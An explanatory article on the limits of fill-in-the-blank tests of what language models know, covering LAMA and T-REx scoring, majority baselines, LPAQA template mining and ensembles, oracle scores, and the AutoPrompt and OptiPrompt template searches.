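# Limits of fill-in-the-blank templates as a measure of what language models know

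## How a fill-in-the-blank test of a language model works

A fill-in-the-blank test, or cloze test, is meant to show which facts a language model has learned from its training text. The tester takes a sentence that states a fact, removes one word and checks whether the model supplies it. For example, the prompt "Dante was born in [MASK]" tests whether the model has learned that Dante was born in Florence. Researchers took up the method in 2019, after models trained on raw text were found to complete many such sentences correctly, and they have since disagreed about what the scores measure. A model may miss a fact it has learned because of how the prompt is worded, or guess the right word without having learned the fact. Much of the disagreement stems from how the test turns the model's probabilities into a final percentage.

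### Two kinds of language model

A language model works on tokens, which are common words and fragments of rarer ones, drawn from a fixed list (the model's vocabulary). To fill a position in a text, the network first computes a vector, a long list of numbers that depends on the surrounding words. From that vector it computes a score $s_w$ for every token $w$ in the vocabulary $V$, and a function known as the softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

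$$p(w) = \frac{\exp(s_w)}{\sum_{v \in V} \exp(s_v)}$$

The model gives every token a probability above zero, and the probabilities add up to one. It therefore always has a most likely token to fill the gap, even if the training text contained nothing about the subject.

Models differ in which surrounding words may influence the vector. A left-to-right model, such as those of the GPT series, predicts each token from the tokens before it, and the probability of a whole text is the product of these steps:

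$$p(w_1, \dots, w_N) = \prod_{t} p(w_t \mid w_1, \dots, w_{t-1})$$

A masked language model predicts a hidden word from the words on both sides of it. The best-known example is BERT, which Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018) trained on English Wikipedia (2.5 billion words) and a collection of books (800 million words). They published two sizes, BERT-base with 110 million parameters and BERT-large with 340 million. They picked 15% of the tokens in each sequence at random, replaced most of them with a mask token, and trained the network to restore the originals. This is a fill-in-the-blank exercise, and they credit the idea to a 1953 paper by Taylor on the cloze task. A tester who wants to know what BERT has learned about Dante can therefore give it a sentence with a gap and read off the probabilities for the missing word, with no further training.

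Where the gap falls matters for a left-to-right model, which uses only the words before the gap. In the prompt "Patrick Oboya plays in [MASK] position", about a footballer, BERT can also use the word "position". A left-to-right model has only "Patrick Oboya plays in", which a club, a city or a country could complete just as well.

### LAMA, from fact to score

*Language Models as Knowledge Bases?* (Petroni, Rocktäschel and colleagues, 2019) introduced LAMA ("language model analysis"), the test whose design later tests followed. Safavi and Koutra (2021), in *Relational World Knowledge Representation in Contextual Language Models*, count it among the earliest and most widely used tests of its kind. LAMA draws on four collections of facts and questions. Later work has mostly used one of these, T-REx, which comes from Wikidata, the public database that accompanies Wikipedia.

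Each item in T-REx is a fact made up of a subject, a relation and an object, such as (Dante, born-in, Florence). There are 41 relations, with at most 1,000 facts for each. An automatic procedure matched every fact to a Wikipedia passage that expresses it, with about 98% accuracy, so BERT's training text very probably contained a statement of nearly every fact.

Petroni and colleagues wrote one template by hand for each relation. A template is a sentence pattern with a slot for the subject and a gap for the object, such as "[X] was born in [MASK]". Filling the slot with a subject gives the prompt. The model then ranks the candidate words for the gap by probability. The fact scores 1 if the top-ranked word is the object recorded in Wikidata, and 0 otherwise. The share of facts that score 1 is the top-1 accuracy, also called precision at one, or P@1.

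This procedure relies on Petroni and colleagues' definition of knowledge, under which a model knows a fact if it "can successfully predict masked objects in cloze sentences" that express the fact. That could mean succeeding on some of those sentences or on all of them. In T-REx, the model gets only one sentence per fact. The paper treats the score as a lower bound on what the model knows because a different template might have produced a better result.

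Petroni and colleagues compared models with vocabularies of very different sizes. BERT had about 30,000 tokens, while ELMo, an older model that combines a left-to-right and a right-to-left network, had about 800,000. Ranking the right token first is harder when there are more candidates, so they had every model rank only the roughly 21,000 tokens that all the vocabularies share.

The object must also be a single token. If an answer had several tokens, the tester would have to decide how many gaps to offer and how to combine their probabilities, and these choices could change the score for reasons unrelated to knowledge. The single-token rule excludes many facts, and which ones it excludes depends on how a given model splits words. *BEAR* (Wiland, Ploner and Akbik, 2024) gives the example of Togo, which is two tokens in the version of BERT that distinguishes capital letters but one in the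 version that ignores them. Of the names of 194 United Nations members, the rule would exclude 32% for the version that distinguishes capitals and 88% for RoBERTa, a later masked model that splits words differently.

The overall accuracy on T-REx is the average of the accuracies on each relation, so a relation with few facts counts as much as one with a thousand.

### How close a wrong answer can be

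Petroni and colleagues print BERT-large's five most probable words for a random selection of prompts, with the natural logarithm of each probability. One of the prompts concerns the composer Francesco Bartolomeo Conti, who was born in Florence:

| Word for the gap in "Francesco Bartolomeo Conti was born in [MASK]" | Log probability | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Rome | −1.8 | about 17% |
| Florence | −1.8 | about 17% |
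| Naples | −1.9 | about 15% |
| Milan | −2.4 | about 9% |
| Bologna | −2.5 | about 8% |

Rome ranks above Florence, the correct answer, so the fact scores 0. But both cities' log probabilities round to −1.8, so they differ by at most 0.1, and Rome is at most about 10% more probable than Florence. A slight change to the network or the sentence could reverse their order and change the score to 1.

The five words are all Italian cities and together have about 65% of the probability. We would expect this from a model that associated Conti with Italy and spread the probability over the larger cities, so the predictions don't show that BERT-large knows where Conti was born. Top-1 accuracy can't capture this partial information. It gives the same 0 to the prompt "Carl III used to communicate in [MASK]", where the recorded answer, Swedish, is not even in the top five.

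A score of 1 can also reflect very different margins between the top two answers. For "Adolphe Adam died in [MASK]", the model gives the correct answer, Paris, a probability of about 61%, and the runner-up, London, about 3%. If it had ranked Florence just above Rome as Conti's birthplace, it would have scored 1 there too.

Some answers score zero only because their form or spelling differs from the recorded answer. When BERT-large fills in what an English bulldog is a subclass of, it gives about 74% probability to "dogs" and 9% to "dog". The recorded answer is "dog", so the test counts this as an error. The same happens with the party of the Australian politician Gordon Scholes, which spells its name "Labor", because the model ranks "Labour" first.

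### The results of 2019

On T-REx, BERT-base reached a top-1 accuracy of 31.1% and BERT-large 32.3%. For comparison, a model that ignored the subject of the sentence and always gave a relation's most common answer would score 22.0%. This score is called the majority baseline. Petroni and colleagues worked out the most common answers from the test facts themselves, so the baseline is the highest score possible with one fixed answer per relation.

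That is high because, in many relations, a few answers are correct for most of the facts. Wiland and colleagues found that Antarctica is the right answer for 72% of the facts in the relation that links a place to its continent, because Wikidata lists many small Antarctic islands and peninsulas. A model that always answers "Antarctica" would score 72% on that relation even if it knew nothing about the places in it.

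The averages also cover very different kinds of relation. In a one-to-one relation, such as between a country and its capital, each subject has its own object. In a many-to-one relation, many subjects share an object, just as many people share a native language. In a many-to-many relation, subjects can share objects and each subject can have several, just as a country can have several neighbours.

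| Type of relation | Relations | Facts | Majority baseline | BERT-base | BERT-large |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-to-one | 2 | 937 | 1.8% | 68.0% | 74.5% |
| Many-to-one | 23 | 20,006 | 23.9% | 32.4% | 34.2% |
| Many-to-many | 16 | 13,096 | 22.0% | 24.7% | 24.3% |
| All of T-REx | 41 | 34,039 | 22.0% | 31.1% | 32.3% |

BERT-base's most impressive result was on one-to-one relations, where it got two in three facts right even though giving the same answer every time almost never works. But only two relations were one-to-one, and they contained under 3% of the facts. On the many-to-many relations, BERT-base scored less than three points above the majority baseline, and the model with three times the parameters did no better. This is weak evidence that the models know about particular subjects, although a model can match the baseline's total while getting different facts right.

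The weakness on many-to-many relations may be partly due to how answers are scored. Wiland and colleagues object that for "Germany shares a border with [MASK]", LAMA counts "Denmark" as a mistake because the expected answer is "Poland". Petroni and colleagues described a safeguard that removes a subject's other valid objects from the ranking before scoring. But this only works for objects listed in the data, so a true answer missing from the data still counts as an error.

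BERT did much better when the recorded object did not have to rank first. The object was among its ten most probable words in about 60% of cases, and among its hundred most probable in about 80%. Conti's Florence is one of the objects that ranked high but not first. This looser criterion is also easier to meet without knowledge, since ten guesses cover most of the plausible answers to a question about, for example, someone's native language.

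In 2019, a comparison between BERT-large and a program trained to extract relations from text drew attention. Petroni and colleagues gave the program the sentences that state the test facts and helped it match names to database entries. It scored 33.8% on T-REx, barely ahead of BERT-large, which had no text to consult at test time. Without the help in matching names, the program scored 6.1%.

The left-to-right models in the study did much worse than BERT. The better of them, Transformer-XL, reached 18.3%, below the majority baseline. But Transformer-XL had trained on 103 million words and BERT on 3.3 billion, so these scores don't establish which kind of model learns facts better.

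The debate started with these figures, but current models score far higher. BEAR, which Wiland and colleagues designed to fix LAMA's faults, allows a fairer comparison across generations of models. It has 7,731 facts, and the correct answers in each relation are spread evenly, so a model gains little by always giving the same answer. The tester fills the blank with each of several candidate answers in turn, and the model scores the complete sentences. For a left-to-right model, the score is the sum of the log probabilities of the tokens, each given the tokens before it. For a masked model, the tester hides the tokens one at a time and adds up the log probabilities the model gives the hidden tokens. The candidate in the highest-scoring sentence counts as the model's answer. This method allows answers with any number of tokens and works for both kinds of model.

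*Self-Aware Knowledge Probing* (Kissling, Merdjanovska and Akbik, 2026) tested old and new models on BEAR. BERT-base scored 18.1% and BERT-large 19.3%. Three newer left-to-right models, all small by present standards, scored higher, with Qwen3.5-9B at 51.0%, Llama-3.1-8B at 62.2% and Gemma-7B at 62.4%. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) found that two much larger systems, GPT-5 and Gemini-3, could reproduce 95–98% of a set of Wikipedia facts when the prompt included the passage leading up to the answer.

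### Probes that need training

A fill-in-the-blank prompt tests a model through its ordinary output. The main alternative is the classifier probe, which Belinkov (2021) reviews in *Probing Classifiers*. The researcher freezes the model, records its internal activations for a set of labelled examples, and trains a small separate classifier to predict a property from those activations, such as whether a word is a noun or a verb. If the classifier does well on new examples, the researcher infers that the activations carry information about the property.

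A classifier's high accuracy is weaker evidence about the model under study than it seems, because the classifier is trained too. Belinkov notes that it may have memorised its training examples, in which case its accuracy reflects the classifier more than the model. LAMA's templates avoid this problem. Petroni and colleagues wrote them without fitting them to any example facts, so the model acquired any associations it has with "Francesco Bartolomeo Conti" before the test began. *AUTOPROMPT* (Shin, Razeghi and colleagues, 2020) gave this as a reason to prefer prompts to classifiers, but then used example facts to search for better templates, and those facts are training data for the templates.

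## The case that a wrong answer may be the template's fault

Researchers look for better templates because they suspect that hand-written ones miss facts the model has learned. For some relations in LAMA, Petroni and colleagues found alternative templates that did better than the one they used, and others that did worse. They defended treating the score as a lower bound on what the model knows by comparing the model with a database.

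A database stores each relation under a fixed name. If the name is "works-for" and a user queries "is-working-for", the user gets nothing back, and the measured accuracy is 0 even if the database holds every fact the user wanted. Similarly, BERT may have learned where Conti was born and still fail the test because the prompt is a poor way to retrieve that fact.

The comparison with a database is imperfect. A database user who gets an empty result knows the query may be wrong, but a language model always has a most probable word, so a tester who gets "Rome" can't tell whether the model lacks the fact or the wording is to blame. A language model can also rank "Florence" first because Conti's name looks Italian, whereas a database returns "Florence" only if someone entered it.

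### Two assumptions

On the lower-bound reading, a model knows at least the facts it gets right, because right answers reflect knowledge stored in the model. It may know more, because wrong answers may be due to the template's wording.

Let $K$ be the set of facts the model knows and $C_t$ the set it gets right with template $t$. If wording can cause failures, $K$ may contain facts that are not in $C_t$. If right answers always reflect knowledge, $C_t$ contains nothing outside $K$:

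$$C_t \subseteq K, \quad \text{and so} \quad |C_t| \le |K|$$

The score is guaranteed to be a lower bound on what a model knows only if the model knows every fact it gets right. Suppose a model knows 300 of 1,000 facts, misses 50 of those because of the template's wording, and correctly guesses 80 of the 700 it doesn't know. It scores 330, which is more than it knows, even though the template hid 50 facts.

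Petroni and colleagues define knowing a fact as predicting its object correctly, so the claim about right answers is true by definition. But they warned that BERT-large's good results don't mean that it succeeds "for the right reasons", since it could have learned which subjects and objects tend to occur together without understanding the sentences that link them. The best evidence for the lower-bound view concerns wrong answers.

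### Why the wording matters

Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2019) argue in *How Can We Know What Language Models Know?* that a model may get a prompt wrong because it learned the fact from sentences worded differently. For example, a model trained on text containing "The birth place of Barack Obama is Honolulu, Hawaii" may still complete "Barack Obama was born in [MASK]" incorrectly.

They illustrate this with DirectX, Microsoft's graphics and games software. These are BERT's probabilities for the right answer and for its main rival under three wordings:

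| Prompt | Microsoft | Intel |
|---|---|---|
| "DirectX is developed by [MASK]" | about 11% | about 35% |
| "DirectX is created by [MASK]" | about 11% | about 10% |
| "[MASK] released the DirectX" | about 17% | under 5% |

The hand-written template, which uses "developed", gives the wrong answer, and the other two give the right one. Changing "developed" to "created" corrected the answer by lowering Intel's probability, but it did not raise Microsoft's. Top-1 accuracy depends on the probabilities of the wrong answers as well as the right one, so a rewording can change the score from 0 to 1 without strengthening the link between DirectX and Microsoft.

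DirectX is one example, and nobody can easily check which sentences about it BERT learned from. In *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?*, Janeiro, Videau and colleagues (2026) ran a more controlled test by training their own models. One model with a billion parameters learned from ordinary English web text, and another learned from the same kind of text after machine translation into Spanish and back, which changed the wording but kept most of the content. The model trained on the original wording scored 72.3% on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, and the other scored 70.0%. On HellaSwag, where the model picks the most sensible continuation of a text, the scores were 44.5% and 40.1%.

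When Janeiro and colleagues scored each answer option in several phrasings and used the most probable one, the gap on ARC-Easy shrank to 0.1 points, and on HellaSwag the retranslated model came out 1.3 points ahead. Extra phrasings wouldn't restore information lost in translation, so the gaps seem to come from wording instead. These are multiple-choice tests, so the size of the effect may not carry over to gap-filling, but the results show that familiarity with a wording can affect a score when the content is nearly the same.

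A template can also fail because it doesn't specify what kind of answer the tester wants. Adolphs, Dhuliawala and Hofmann (2021), in *How to Query Language Models?*, note that "Who does Neuer play for?" has two correct answers, Bayern Munich and Germany. They dealt with such ambiguity by putting a completed example of the same relation before the prompt. Without an example, BERT-large's top prediction for "Rodmarton is a [MASK]", about an English village, was "farmer", at 3.9%. After an example stating that an airport is an airport, its top predictions were "town" (16.9%) and "village" (14.7%). After one stating that Nantmor is a village, it gave "village" 75.5%.

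The example shows that BERT's answer "farmer" wasn't evidence of ignorance, because the original prompt didn't make clear that Rodmarton was a place. It is not proof that BERT knew what Rodmarton was, although Adolphs and colleagues take it as such. The Nantmor sentence contains the answer, so the model could repeat it. The airport sentence only indicates that Rodmarton is a place, but "town" or "village" is then a reasonable guess for an English name ending in "-ton".

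BERT-large's score on T-REx rose from 32.5% to 44.8% with ten examples whose subjects were similar to the one in the prompt. The relations that gained most were mostly ambiguous, as the explanation predicts, and "[X] is the capital of [MASK]", which is hardly ambiguous, lost 8.6 points with five examples. But "[X] is located in [MASK]", where the recorded answer is a continent, had one of the largest gains, 55.8 points with five examples. Antarctica is correct for 72% of that relation's facts, so five examples drawn from it at random would include Antarctica more than 99% of the time. Such examples clarify the question but also supply the most common answer.

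Sentence structure affects a model's score even when the information stays the same. Linzbach, Dimitrov and colleagues (2024), in *Dissecting Paraphrases*, built 34 million prompts to separate the effects of structure and information. They added a hint about the type of answer, either as a clause, as in "Paris is the capital of [MASK], which is a country", or as an apposition, a noun phrase placed directly beside the word it describes. BERT-base scored 27.9% on their version of T-REx with no hint. The clause raised the score to 36.5%, while the apposition lowered it slightly, to 26.3%. For each fact they picked the hint that most favoured the right answer, which inflates the scores, but they did so for both forms. The form made less difference when the hint was about the subject, with scores of 33.6% for the clause and 32.1% for the apposition.

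### How LPAQA finds better templates

If a template's wording can keep a model from giving facts it knows, trying more wordings should recover some of those facts. Jiang and colleagues developed a procedure for doing this and released the resulting templates as LPAQA, the "LM Prompt And Query Archive". They collected about 950 Wikidata facts per relation on average, none of which appear in LAMA's T-REx test, and used them to find and choose templates. They generated the candidate templates in two ways.

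The first method was to mine templates from Wikipedia by searching for sentences that contain both the subject and the object of an example fact, on the assumption that such sentences usually express the relation. For example, the words between the two names in "Barack Obama was born in Hawaii" give the template "[X] was born in [MASK]".

This fails for "The capital of France is Paris", where the only word between the names is "is". So they also used a parser, a program that finds the grammatical links between words. They found the shortest chain of links from subject to object and kept everything from the leftmost word on that chain to the rightmost. Here the chain runs from "France" through "of", "capital" and "is" to "Paris", so the template is "capital of [X] is [MASK]". They discarded templates over ten words long or made up only of punctuation and very common words, and kept the 40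 most frequent.

Mining finds wordings that a person might not think of, but some of them don't express the relation. Their other method, paraphrasing, stays closer to a template that already works. A translation program turned the template into seven German versions and each of those into seven English ones. Jiang and colleagues ranked the 49 results by the probability of the whole round trip:

$$P(\text{German} \mid \text{original}) \times P(\text{new English} \mid \text{German})$$

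In this way "[X] shares a border with [MASK]" could become "[X] has a common border with [MASK]" or "[X] adjoins [MASK]".

The simplest way to use the candidates is to measure each one's accuracy on the example facts and keep the best. But different templates may suit different facts, so Jiang and colleagues also combined them in ensembles. For subject $x$, relation $r$ and candidate answer $y$, the weighted ensemble computes

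$$s(y \mid x, r) = \sum_{i=1}^{T} w_{r,i} \, \log P(y \mid x, t_{r,i})$$

Here $t_{r,i}$ is the $i$-th of $T$ templates for the relation and $w_{r,i}$ is its weight. The weights are positive and add up to one. A softmax over all candidate answers turns the scores into probabilities. Training adjusts the weights, but not BERT itself, to make the correct objects of the example facts as probable as possible. With 40 templates for each of 41 relations, the procedure learns about 1,600 weights. A simpler version gives the best few templates equal weight.

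Averaging logarithms penalises an answer that any of the templates makes very improbable. If we average the plain probabilities from the three DirectX prompts, Intel ranks first with at least 15% against Microsoft's 13%, because one template gives Intel such a high probability. If we average the logarithms, Microsoft ranks first with −2.07 against at most −2.18 for Intel, because Intel has a low probability when the prompt is "[MASK] released the DirectX".

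### How much the scores rose

Jiang and colleagues repeated the T-REx test with the new templates. They also calculated a stricter score by averaging accuracy over the distinct answers in each relation, so that rare answers count as much as common ones. In the native-language relation, for example, more than half of the recorded answers are French.

| | BERT-base | BERT-large | BERT-base, answers weighted equally | BERT-large, answers weighted equally |
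|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority baseline | 22.0% | 22.0% | 2.2% | 2.2% |
| Hand-written template | 31.1% | 32.3% | 22.8% | 25.7% |
| Best single template | 34.1% | 39.4% | 22.8% | 28.1% |
| Weighted ensemble | 39.6% | 43.9% | 26.6% | 30.7% |

Each figure for new templates is the best result from four sets of candidates, so it slightly overstates how well they perform. For BERT-base, mined templates used one at a time reached only 31.4%, and reaching 34.1% required paraphrases of the hand-written ones.

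BERT-large's ensemble score is still more than 11 points above the score that drew attention in 2019, with no change to the model. The templates also affect the comparison between the two models. BERT-large led by 5.3 points with the best single templates but by only 1.2 with the hand-written ones, so a tester who relied on LAMA's wording would have concluded that tripling the parameters hardly helped.

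On the stricter score, however, BERT-base gained nothing from a better single template, so its three extra points on the ordinary score must have come mainly from common answers. The ensemble raised the stricter score by 3.8 points for BERT-base and 5.0 for BERT-large, less than half as much as it raised the ordinary score. Some of the apparent knowledge may therefore be a better fit to the most common answers.

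Guessing from names can't explain most of the gain. On a harder version of T-REx, which leaves out facts that a model could guess from the form of the names, Jiang and colleagues found that the ensemble raised BERT-base's score from 21.3% to 29.4% and BERT-large's from 24.2% to 34.5%. These gains are almost as large as on the full test. On Google-RE, a smaller part of LAMA that covers people's birth dates, birthplaces and places of death, neither model gained a full percentage point.

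Some individual relations changed far more than the averages:

| Relation | Hand-written template | Replacement | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Religion | "[X] is affiliated with the [MASK] religion" | "[X] who converted to [MASK]" | 60.0 |
| Position in a team | "[X] plays in [MASK] position" | "[X] plays at [MASK] position" | 23.2 |
| Subclass | "[X] is a subclass of [MASK]" | "[X] is a type of [MASK]" | 22.7 |
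| Record label | "[X] is represented by music label [MASK]" | "[X] recorded for [MASK]" | 17.2 |
| Country of origin | "[X] was created in [MASK]" | "[X] was made in [MASK]" | 10.8 |

Jiang and colleagues noticed that mined templates helped most where the hand-written template had complicated syntax or unusual wording. "Is a subclass of" is unusual wording, since few people outside computing would describe a bulldog that way.

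For religion, Adolphs and colleagues have a better explanation. The recorded answers are nouns, such as "Christianity". "Converted to" calls for a noun, but "affiliated with the [MASK] religion" calls for an adjective, such as "Christian", so BERT could give the right religion and score zero, just as it did with "dogs" for "dog". Their own results support this, because putting one completed example before the original template raised accuracy by 51 points. Most of the 60-point gain is probably a correction to the scoring, and it strongly supports the claim that wrong answers can be the template's fault.

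The one-word edits are harder to interpret. "Plays in" and "plays at" mean the same thing here, and the model and facts are the same, so the 23.2-point difference can't reflect a difference in what BERT has learned. At least one score must be an inaccurate measure of its knowledge. On the lower-bound view, the lower score is inaccurate because "plays in" fails to elicit positions that BERT knows. But the higher score could be the misleading one. BERT-large's top two answers for the footballer Patrick Oboya were "centre" and "center", with "midfielder" third. If "plays at" makes football terms more probable for every player, the score will rise for footballers in general, even if BERT knows nothing about individual players.

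The ensemble weights raise a similar doubt. For religion, "[X] who converted to [MASK]" got a weight of 0.615, and the next highest, 0.190, went to "[MASK] tirthankara [X]". A tirthankara is a spiritual teacher in Jainism, so the second template is unsuitable for asking about most people's religion. Training kept it because the procedure requires only that a template improve predictions on the example facts.

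### Counting a fact if any template works

Even the best ensemble misses facts that one of its templates gets right. Jiang and colleagues measured this with an oracle score, which credits a fact if at least one template in the set produces the correct object. The score was 52.6% for BERT-base and 56.1% for BERT-large. Nobody could achieve it in practice, because picking the right template for each fact requires knowing the answer.

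If right answers always reflect stored knowledge, then every template's correct answers belong to $K$, and so does their union. The oracle score, which counts that union, is therefore the best lower bound. BERT-base would know more than half of T-REx, compared with the 31.1% measured with the hand-written templates.

But the oracle score also collects every lucky guess. Adding a template can raise it and can never lower it, because wrong answers cost nothing once another template has succeeded. Suppose that for a fact the model doesn't know, each of 40 templates has a 2% chance of producing the right word by luck, and that the templates succeed or fail independently. The chance that at least one succeeds is

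$$1 - (1 - 0.02)^{40} \approx 0.55$$

The oracle would credit the model with about 55% of the facts it doesn't know. On these numbers, a model that knew none of the facts would score higher under the oracle than BERT-base did.

The independence assumption is only illustrative and is certainly too strong. Templates for one relation share many words, and a model that tends to give French as a person's native language will do so with most of them. If all 40 templates produced correct answers for exactly the same facts, they would credit the model with only 2% of the facts it doesn't know, the same as a single template. If templates tend to succeed together, the figure is between 2% and 55%.

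The 2% is also only an example. A model that picked at random from LAMA's 21,000 words would get credit for about 0.2% of facts over 40 independent tries. But BERT usually picks a word of the right type. A relation in T-REx has about 150 distinct answers on average, and a model that chose evenly among those would have a 0.7% chance of being right on each try, or about 23% over 40 independent tries. A model that favoured the common answers would do better.

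Conti's birthplace shows how a model could get a fact right by luck. BERT-large scored Florence almost as high as Rome among a handful of Italian cities. At least one of 40 wordings would very likely put Florence first, and the oracle would then count the fact as known.

Researchers still use this kind of score. In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) asked 13 models reworded questions and credited a question if any version got a correct answer. In some cases, a model answered about 30% of the questions correctly only when they were reworded. They treat the result as a measure of hidden knowledge, and argue that luck is very unlikely when a model writes its own answer, since even someone who knew only that the capital of France was a city would have thousands to choose from. This argument is good if the model guesses evenly among thousands of cities, but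 much weaker if the model has narrowed the choice to a handful, as with Conti.

One safeguard is to require repeated success. Calderon and colleagues sampled eight answers to each question. They counted a fact as stored only if more than half of the gradable answers were correct for at least one of two prompts that resembled the training text. This excludes answers that came up once by chance, but not a guess that the model makes every time. By this standard, the strongest models had stored nearly all the facts, but they failed to recall 25–33% of them when asked ordinary questions unless they could reason first.

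Janeiro and colleagues also think one successful wording is enough to show knowledge, but they use a different safeguard. They reword every option in a multiple-choice question and compare the most probable version of each, so the wrong answers get the same advantage as the right one. For their English model with a billion parameters, rewording only the correct answers raised accuracy on ARC-Easy by about 8 points, and rewording only the wrong ones lowered it by about 12. When they reworded both, accuracy fell slightly on ARC-Easy, from 72.3% to 70.5%, and from 44.4% to 41.3% on HellaSwag. Part of the original score had come from wrong options that were easy to reject because they were badly phrased.

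The oracle score has no such check. A similar rule would score each candidate word by its highest probability across all templates. The DirectX fact would then change from right to wrong, because Intel's highest probability is 35% and Microsoft's is 17%. That rule may be too harsh, since probabilities from different sentences aren't strictly comparable. In "[MASK] released the DirectX", "They" and "It" also fit the gap and together take about 15%, which leaves less for any company.

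## Templates generated automatically for one model

LPAQA's candidate templates come from Wikipedia and a translation program, and the model under test only helps to choose among them. But a wording that suits one model may not suit another, because models learn from different text and split words differently. *Can discrete information extraction prompts generalize across language models?* (Rakotonirina, Dessì and colleagues, 2023) compares BERT-base with DistilBERT, a smaller network trained to imitate BERT. With LAMA's hand-written templates, BERT-base scored 34.8% and DistilBERT 6.8%. With templates fitted separately to each model by a method called OptiPrompt, they scored 48.3% and 44.8%. Part of the rise may come from the example facts used in the fitting, but 6.8% is so low for an imitation of BERT that the hand-written wording probably suited DistilBERT poorly.

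Shin and colleagues developed AutoPrompt in 2020 to search for templates that fit a particular model. They preferred templates to classifier probes because a probe's own trained parameters can produce a false positive. A template can store far less information than a probe. A simple classifier that chooses among 150 answers using one of BERT-base's 768-number vectors has about 115,000 parameters, while an AutoPrompt template is typically five tokens from a vocabulary of about 30,000, or about 74 bits. Still, picking one answer out of 150 takes only about seven bits, so a template could encode a relation's most common answer.

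Shin and colleagues compared AutoPrompt with a classifier probe on labelling film reviews as positive or negative. For BERT, the probe scored 83.4%, AutoPrompt 82.3% and a hand-written template 63.2%. AutoPrompt also used extra parameters here, because they trained a small classifier to pick the words that would count as "positive" and "negative" answers. Factual tests don't need this step, since the recorded object is already a word.

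### How AutoPrompt searches

An AutoPrompt template for facts consists of the subject, a fixed number of "trigger" tokens and the gap. Every trigger starts as the mask token. The search then replaces one trigger at a time with a word that makes the right answers to the example facts more probable.

Testing all 30,000 words in one position would take 30,000 runs of the network for every batch of examples, so AutoPrompt first makes a shortlist. Each token enters the network as an embedding, a vector that represents it. The gradient $g$ gives the rate at which the log probability of the right answer changes as each number in the trigger's embedding changes. If that rate stayed constant, replacing the current embedding $e$ with a new word's embedding $w_{\text{in}}$ would change the log probability by

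$$\Delta \log p(y \mid x_{\text{prompt}}) \approx (w_{\text{in}} - e)^{T} g$$

where $y$ is the right answer and $x_{\text{prompt}}$ the prompt. This is a first-order approximation. The term $e^{T} g$ is the same for every candidate, so AutoPrompt can rank them by the dot product $w_{\text{in}}^{T} g$ alone. The shortlist is the $k$ words with the highest values:

$$V_{\text{cand}} = \underset{w \in V}{\text{top-}k} \left[ w_{\text{in}}^{T} \, \nabla \log p(y \mid x_{\text{prompt}}) \right]$$

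This example of one swap uses invented numbers and two-number embeddings instead of BERT-base's 768-number embeddings. The prompt is "Dante [trigger] [MASK]", and the right answer is Florence. The trigger is still the mask token, with embedding (0.3, 0.2), and Florence has a log probability of −4.0, which is a probability of about 1.8%. The gradient is (2, −1), so its dot product with the current embedding is 0.4.

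| Candidate (all numbers invented) | Embedding | Dot product with gradient | Predicted change in log probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| near | (0.9, 0.1) | 1.7 | +1.3 |
| outside | (0.7, −0.2) | 1.6 | +1.2 |
| the | (0.3, 0.3) | 0.3 | −0.1 |
| seven | (−0.3, 0.5) | −1.1 | −1.5 |

With $k = 2$, the shortlist is "near" and "outside". AutoPrompt runs the network with each in place. Suppose Florence's log probability is −3.1 with "near" and −2.6 with "outside". The search keeps "outside", which raises Florence's probability to about 7.4%. The approximation had ranked "near" first, but it is reliable only for small changes to an embedding, and swapping one word for another is usually a large change. The search therefore tests the shortlisted words instead of relying on the predictions.

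In a real run, the search computes the gradient on one batch of example facts and tests the shortlist on another. After each round, Shin and colleagues also tested the template on facts they had held back from the search, and at the end they kept the one that had done best.

### What the search found

Shin and colleagues collected up to 1,000 facts for each of LAMA's 41 relations, none of them in the test, and held back a fifth of them. They excluded proper nouns and any word that was an object in the training facts from the triggers, to keep common answers out of the template.

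In *Unnatural language processing*, Kervadec, Franzon and Baroni (2023) ran AutoPrompt on OPT-1.3b, a left-to-right model with 1.3 billion parameters. For the relation between a place and its continent, AutoPrompt produced the template "[X] Antarctica = sequelsStationrough [MASK]", which contains "Antarctica", the right answer to most of LAMA's questions about continents. The bar on including answers in templates is meant to prevent this.

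AutoPrompt raised BERT-base's score on T-REx to 43.3% with seven triggers and 42.9% with five. Both scores are higher than those of LPAQA's best single template (34.1%) and its weighted ensemble (39.6%), although AutoPrompt uses only one template per relation.

The templates are rarely grammatical. For a player's position, AutoPrompt found "[X] ediatric striker ice baseman defensive [MASK]", which is a fragment of "pediatric" followed by sports terms. The score on that relation rose from 0.5% with the hand-written template to 41.7%. For musical genre, one AutoPrompt template was "[X] freaking genre orchestra fiction acid [MASK]", and the score rose from 0.75% with "[X] plays [MASK] music" to 55.42%.

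These two jumps are weak evidence of recovered knowledge. *Factual Probing Is [MASK]* (Zhong, Friedman and Chen, 2021) found that the genre template makes BERT answer "jazz" more than 95% of the time, and jazz is the recorded answer for about 55% of the genre facts. A model that called every player a midfielder would score 41.7% on positions. The ban on recorded answers kept "jazz" and "midfielder" out of the templates, but it allowed "acid" and "defensive" just before the gap, and "acid jazz" and "defensive midfielder" are common phrases. The last trigger seems to matter most, because when Rakotonirina and colleagues deleted one token at a time from BERT-base's templates, accuracy fell furthest without the last one.

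AutoPrompt did worse than the hand-written template on some relations. For example, the hand-written "[X] is the capital of [MASK]" scored 73.9%, while AutoPrompt's replacement scored 40.2%. The search had only 310 example facts for this relation, and the hand-written template is about as clear as a template can be.

The results for single relations are also unstable. Shin and colleagues report 43.8% for musicians' record labels, but Zhong and colleagues got 4.2% with the templates that Shin and colleagues had released. On capitals, the released template scored higher than reported, at 56.2%. The averages over all relations are close, at 42.9% and 42.2%, so they don't show these differences. The released templates may have come from a different run of the search, which Shin and colleagues call "sometimes brittle".

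### Learned vectors in place of words

AutoPrompt has to jump from one word's embedding to another's because a template must consist of tokens. But the network itself only receives vectors, and it can process a vector that matches no word. Zhong and colleagues used this in OptiPrompt, whose templates have the form

$$t_r = [X]\; v_1\; v_2 \dots v_m\; [\text{MASK}]$$

where each $v_i$ is a vector of 768 numbers for BERT-base. Suppose a relation has $n$ example facts, and let $q_j$ be the probability that BERT gives to the right answer for the $j$-th fact when these vectors are in the prompt. Training minimises the loss

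$$L(v_1, \dots, v_m) = -\frac{1}{n} \sum_{j=1}^{n} \log q_j$$

The loss is the average negative log probability of the right answers, so it falls as they become more probable. Training adjusts the vectors by small steps in the direction that lowers the loss, while BERT's own weights stay fixed. The gradient is reliable for small steps, so no shortlist is needed.

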